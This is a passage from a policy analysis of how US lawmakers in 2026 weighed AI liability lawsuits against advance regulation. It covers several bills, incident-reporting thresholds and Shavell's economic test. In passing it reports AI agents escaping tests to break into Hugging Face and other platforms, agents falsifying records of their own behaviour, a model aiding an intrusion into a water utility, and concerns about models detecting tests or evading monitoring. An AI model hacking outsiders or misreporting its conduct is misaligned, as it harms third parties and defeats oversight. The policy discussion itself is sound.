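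## The choice in Washington between lawsuits and rules in advance

A government can order a precaution that no developer, insurer or rival has a financial reason to pay for. In autumn 2026, after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, politicians in Washington argued over whether to order such precautions in advance or rely on lawsuits after harm occurred.

### The administration's position

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and former White House AI czar David Sacks want developers to pay when their products do harm. Both argue that existing liability law would work better than new rules, according to *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland, 2026). President Trump also rejected new safeguards and said the Justice Department should intervene if models got out of hand.

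The case for relying on lawsuits is reasonable, because a judge examines one accident with the evidence in hand, while an agency has to guess which accidents will happen and write rules for all of them. But that case holds only if existing law would make a careless developer pay. For agents, that is often doubtful, because hacking laws require intent and negligence law seldom compensates purely financial loss. Eastland adds that few precedents show how careful developers must be, or how courts should divide blame between the developer who built an agent and the user who instructed it.

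On 9 October, after Anthropic disclosed a breach, the president's new AI task force warned that companies "must immediately disclose incidents involving their models" and repair any harm. It threatened unspecified consequences. The warning is in tension with a preference for existing law, because a duty to report incidents before anyone sues is a rule in advance, and no federal statute imposes a general reporting duty on AI developers.

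*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that in early December the task force gave frontier developers until the end of the month to hire outside safety auditors. Reuters named six companies that had agreed: Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. The deadline implements a voluntary accord they signed with Trump on 29 September. A company that publicly promised an audit and then skipped it might face a claim for deceiving its customers, like the one California has brought against OpenAI, but the promise itself is not a law.

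Hashim and colleagues also say the administration's current approach amounts to approval before release. If they are right, officials who had said they preferred lawsuits were by December already deciding which models the public could use, though no statute set out how to decide.

### Three bills on liability

At a Senate subcommittee hearing on rogue AI agents on 30 September, lawmakers asked how liability could apply to developers (LaCasse, *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability*). The subcommittee's chairman, the Missouri Republican Josh Hawley, called for new AI regulation. That put him at odds with much of his party and the White House (Roll Call, *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents*, 2026).

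The next day, Hawley and the Connecticut Democrat Chris Murphy announced the AI Agent Accountability Act. Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat in the House, followed on 7 October with a draft of the CLAIM Act. The third proposal is part of a much larger safety bill, the SAFE AI Act, from the Democrats Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer and the Republican Celeste Maloy. They released an outline in November and draft text on 2 December.

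| | AI Agent Accountability Act | CLAIM Act | SAFE AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is liable | Developers and operators of agents | Developers | Developers |
| For what | Hacking by an agent | Harm caused by an agent | Unintended actions by a model |
| To whom | Federal and state attorneys general could bring cases | Injured third parties | Third parties |
| On what standard | Different tests for developers and operators | Easier for the claimant than current law | The model's action was unintended |
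| Status in early December 2026 | Announced | Draft | Discussion draft |

The Hawley–Murphy bill would amend the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the federal hacking law. *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊* (葉, 2026), a Taiwanese news report, describes one liability standard for operators and another for developers. An operator would be liable if it knew that its agent would recklessly cause damage or loss by hacking. A developer would be liable if it failed to take reasonable steps to prevent hacking and knew, or should have known, that its agent could hack.

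The developer's standard would change the Hugging Face case considerably. OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, so it could hardly deny knowing that they might be able to. The dispute would be over whether its isolation and monitoring were reasonable, as in a negligence claim. But the claim would arise under a statute that already counts the cost of investigating an intrusion as a loss. The bill would therefore address both the need to prove intent and the courts' reluctance to compensate financial loss, the two obstacles Hugging Face faces.

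The hacking law lets victims sue, but it bars civil suits over negligently designed software. Unless the amendment overrides that bar, a victim might have to wait for an attorney general to act.

Both standards carry criminal and civil liability, and Murphy says executives could go to prison. Prison can deter people who could never pay the damages, which is why Shavell listed criminal penalties among the remedies for judgment-proof defendants. However, American criminal law usually requires more than ordinary carelessness, so a prosecution based on what a developer should have known would be controversial. Such prosecutions might also make engineers more reluctant to write down what they suspect.

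Wu (2026) reports in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* that Trahan's bill would make it easier for third parties to sue developers. The wholesaler whose records an agent wiped and the customer cheated by another firm's sales agent are both third parties, but a teenager who confides in a chatbot is a user. If the bill helps only third parties, it would do little for families like the Raines unless it also counted the parents as third parties.

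How much a liability law would help a stranger depends on which obstacle it removes. A law that created a duty to avoid causing financial loss, but still required the claimant to prove carelessness, would resemble Ramakrishnan's first repair to negligence law. Shifting the burden of proof to the developer would add the second repair, and strict liability would go further than either.

The SAFE AI Act appears to go furthest. Hashim and colleagues call its liability regime ambitious and say it would hold developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties. On that description, liability would depend on what the model did rather than how careful the developer was, which is close to strict liability. It would cover, for example, an agent that broke into someone else's server to complete a task.

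The word "unintended" in the bill would cause disputes. At the September hearing, a cybersecurity executive described a model that had guided an attacker into the control network of a water utility and tried more than 2,800 attacks on its login credentials. The attacker intended the intrusion, but the developer did not. If the developer's intention counts, the bill would make developers pay for much deliberate misuse. If the user's intention counts instead, the utility would need other grounds to sue.

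Hawley and the Illinois Democrat Dick Durbin had already proposed a broader bill in 2025, the AI LEAD Act, which would apply product liability to AI systems. According to a Senate Judiciary Committee summary, deployers would also be liable if they substantially modified a system or intentionally misused it. The bill prescribes no safety measures and leaves companies to decide how to avoid being sued. It would suit the chatbot cases better than the three newer proposals would, because it covers harm from AI systems in general, not only harm to strangers.

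Any of these bills that have not passed when the current Congress ends in early January 2027 will lapse, and their sponsors will have to start again. Even if the SAFE AI Act passes, Hashim and colleagues expect most of its measures to take 18 months to start, although the Commerce Secretary could halt a dangerous model almost immediately.

### Which incidents companies must report

These claims are of little use to a victim who never learns that an AI agent was responsible. California, New York and Illinois require frontier developers to report "critical safety incidents". *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review, explains that these incidents cause more than 50 deaths or injuries or $1 billion in damage, or involve deception by a model that materially increases the risk of a catastrophe. California's law also covers a loss of control that kills or injures even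 one person, but it leaves out most intrusions that cause only a loss of money or data.

Suppose a developer's agents broke into 40 companies on separate occasions and cost each of them $50 million. The total damage would be $2 billion, but each incident would fall far below $1 billion. Unless someone was hurt or the deception test applied, the developer would not have to disclose any of them.

A smaller incident is most likely to qualify under the deception test. OpenAI's agents had falsified parts of some records of their own behaviour, which sounds like the kind of conduct legislators had in mind. But the developer is the first to decide whether the deception materially increased the risk of a catastrophe. MIT Technology Review concluded that OpenAI probably had no legal duty to disclose its agents' attacks. In May, agents hijacked a German wiki and the coding platform RubyGems, and OpenAI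 did not reveal this until outside researchers found out.

Legislators had some reason to set the threshold high. Developers provoke bad behaviour in tests every day, and a duty to report all of it would give officials too many trivial reports to handle. But a threshold based on damage excludes near misses, which are the incidents most useful as warnings. A duty to report every unauthorised entry into an outsider's computer would be easy to apply and produce far fewer reports than a duty to report all bad behaviour in tests.

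California came closer to this in 2024, when its legislature passed SB 1047, a bill with broader incident reporting and annual audits. The governor vetoed it, and legislators passed a narrower law the next year. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), from the Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, outlines the SAFE AI Act, which would add federal incident reporting and let states adopt stronger rules. For now, officials who want to know about anything short of a catastrophe have to sue or use the investigative powers in consumer protection law, as Alabama, California and Montana have done.

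### Shavell's test

Shavell's 1984 paper offers a way to decide when lawsuits are enough. The table puts its four considerations as questions.

| Question | Lawsuits work better if | Rules in advance work better if |
|---|---|---|
| Who knows more about the risk? | The company does | The authority does |
| Can the company pay for the whole harm? | It can | The harm could exceed its assets |
| Could the company escape a suit? | Victims can trace the harm to it | The harm is thinly spread, slow to appear or hard to trace |
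| What does each system cost to run? | Accidents are rare, so few cases reach court | A cheap rule would prevent many expensive cases |

The authority's knowledge matters because it has to apply the same rule to companies it cannot tell apart. Suppose a precaution costs $20 million and would prevent $5 million of expected harm at a small developer and $100 million at a large one. If both can pay for any harm they cause, liability leads only the large developer to buy it, for a net gain of $80 million. A rule requiring both to buy it would gain $65 million, because the small developer would spend $15 million more than the expected harm it prevented.

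The answer changes if the large developer could pay for only a tenth of the harm. Its expected liability would fall to $10 million, so it would refuse to spend $20 million, and liability would prevent nothing. The clumsy rule would still produce a gain of $65 million.

The arguments for lawsuits mostly apply to injuries to chatbot users. The developer can see how people use its product and can adjust it far more finely than an agency could. Large developers can pay damages. A company of OpenAI's size would survive an award like the $59 million that the Florida jury set for one death. Families can often trace the harm because the conversation is on the victim's phone. Courts also deal only with the cases that go wrong, while an inspector would have to watch every chatbot company all the time.

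Even here, lawsuits sometimes fall short. A chatbot that made millions of people slightly lonelier would do real harm, but nobody would hire a lawyer over their small share of it. A start-up could run out of money to pay damages after a few deaths. Regulators can also understand age checks as well as companies do, so a legislature has little reason to wait for a jury to decide they are needed. It would be sensible to set rules in advance for children and leave the rest to lawsuits.

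For AGI-scale harm, the hardest question is who knows more about the risks, developers or officials. Developers know much more about how their models behave. But an authority could collect warnings from every company, and intelligence agencies may know more about who wants to build a biological weapon. Neither side knows much about hazards that nobody has thought of. High reporting thresholds also weaken the authority's position, because officials cannot learn from incidents that companies do not have to report, and critics can then cite that ignorance as a reason not to let them regulate.

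Ability to pay favors rules in advance much more clearly. A $50 billion company that caused $1 trillion of harm could pay for only a twentieth of it, and no company could pay for human extinction. The chance of escaping suit also favors rules, because survivors might be unable to tell which of several models was responsible, or the courts might no longer be working. The kind of evidence that has helped claimants so far may not remain available. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety testing group Apollo Research, told the September hearing that models might develop languages people cannot understand within as little as 12 months, and that there was no reliable way to monitor them.

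Lawsuits cost less to administer in principle, because a court spends nothing on a disaster that never happens, but the saving is too small to matter here. If an agency that cost $500 million a year cut the annual chance of a $1 trillion harm by 0.05 percentage points, the expected harm it prevented would equal its budget. The rules would also cost companies money, but few companies train frontier models, so an agency would have few to inspect.

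The four answers should not carry equal weight. For the largest harms, the second question matters more than the first, because a developer's superior knowledge is useful only if the developer has a reason to act on it. A company that would bear a twentieth of the loss has only that fraction of the incentive to prevent it.

In a companion model published the same year, Shavell found that using both liability and regulation is generally better than using either alone, and that the required standard should then be lower than if regulation worked by itself. The standard makes every company take basic care, including those that could not pay damages, and liability gives the riskier ones a reason to do more. He therefore thought that meeting the standard should not by itself protect a company from being sued.

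The fate of state law matters because states supply most American tort law. In September, Senate negotiators were working on a bill that would create a duty of care for AI companies and let the government block unsafe models, but would override state AI laws, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). If the override covered claims for damages, the federal standard would become a maximum rather than a minimum. A coalition that includes Consumer Reports and Common Sense Media objected two days later in a letter to Senate leaders, published by the advocacy group ARI (2026). The letter asked for binding government standards, compulsory independent audits and continued freedom for states to go further. The SAFE AI Act and the two rival safety bills that Congress was considering in December would leave stronger state laws in force.

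### Filling gaps or taking the lead

Scholars had debated the same choice in 2024. In an article for *Lawfare*, a website on law and national security, Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung argued that tort law should play an important but secondary role, mainly filling gaps until the government had a proper system of regulation. According to Weil, who replied that August, they doubted that tort law could deal with very large harms or keep up with the technology, and worried that some developers would irrationally press on regardless of the liability they faced. They also thought strict liability might hold back useful innovation.

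Weil wants liability at the centre of AI policy, with other policies filling the gaps. AI developers, like polluters, create risks that other people bear, and the standard economic remedy is to make them pay. For carbon dioxide, a tax is the best way to do this, because emissions are easy to measure but nobody can trace a particular flood to a particular power station. Weil thinks a tax on AI risk would be hard to set, because nobody can say how much risk a given training run adds, but that investigators can often trace an injury to a particular system and its developer.

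The comparison works well for the harms courts have seen so far, but less well for a catastrophe, where tracing the cause may be impossible or useless. Weil proposes collecting the money earlier, through punitive damages for near misses. But this requires a jury to estimate how much risk the system created, the same estimate he considers too difficult to base a tax on.

His second argument is that regulation adds little to full liability. If a safety practice is clearly worth its cost, a company that expects to pay for the harm will adopt it anyway. Regulators are left with the doubtful cases, where they will make some rules too strict and others too lax. This reasoning is sound only if the company can pay, which the judgment-proof developer that turned down a $200 million precaution against $1 billion of expected harm could not.

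Weil's best argument is that strict liability gives developers a reason to research safety, which they need to do because today's best practices will not be enough for very capable systems. A developer that has met a fixed requirement, or taken what a court considers reasonable care, gains nothing legally by inventing something safer. Under strict liability it does gain, because every accident it prevents saves it money. Weil says his opponents accept that only strict liability has this advantage over negligence.

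Regulators can create a similar incentive by requiring a result instead of a method. The draft SAFE AI Act would require models to meet government safety standards and let the Commerce Secretary block one that seemed unacceptably dangerous. A developer that could not sell its model until it was safe enough would have a strong reason to pay for the research. It would be hard to measure whether the developer had succeeded, particularly if the model could detect that it was being tested.

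The two sides also disagreed about the Price-Anderson Act, which van der Merwe and his co-authors had suggested as a possible model. Weil replied that engineers know how to make a reactor safe, so a government can write rules that work and limit what operators owe. He argued that no rules would work for AI, short of a worldwide ban on models above a certain level of capability. That is a good reason not to limit developers' liability, but a weaker one for preferring liability to regulation. If nobody can make a system safe, the threat of damages cannot make it safe either. It could only deter a company from building the system, which a government could also forbid directly.

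Weil's reply, *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, still leaves room for regulation. Developers may be unable to keep out hackers working for a hostile government, so he would accept some security rules and direct government help. Lawsuits also cannot address some harms. In one of his examples, Meta publishes a model, Chinese companies learn from it, and OpenAI, hurrying to stay ahead, releases something dangerous. No court would make Meta pay for that, so he thinks direct regulation of open releases may be justified. If governments took over AI development, private lawsuits would lose much of their force, but so would most regulation.

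His compulsory insurance is also partly regulation, as he admits, because a developer could not deploy a potentially dangerous model without enough insurance or enough capital of its own. The remaining disagreement is therefore about whether legislators can repair liability law to cover catastrophic risk, and whether an agency could understand AI well enough to do better.

Bessent and Sacks favour keeping liability law as it is, so the administration shares neither position. Weil agrees with his opponents that existing law does too little to deter very large harms. He wants legislators to introduce strict liability, near-miss damages and compulsory insurance, and warns readers not to assume he would leave the matter to judges. Van der Merwe and his co-authors wanted lawsuits to fill the gaps in a regulatory system that Congress has still not created.

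The events of 2026 gave each side some support. Agents broke out of tests and did limited damage, which is the kind of warning Weil's scheme depends on. But the main victim, Hugging Face, did not sue. Its chief executive, Clément Delangue, said the company lacked the resources and instead asked OpenAI for $100 million worth of computing power, according to *Media Monitor*. Weil told *MIT Technology Review* there were plausible grounds for a negligence claim. Under current law, such a claim would probably recover no more than the cost of the investigation. If near-miss damages had been available, a lawyer might well have taken the case for a share of the award.
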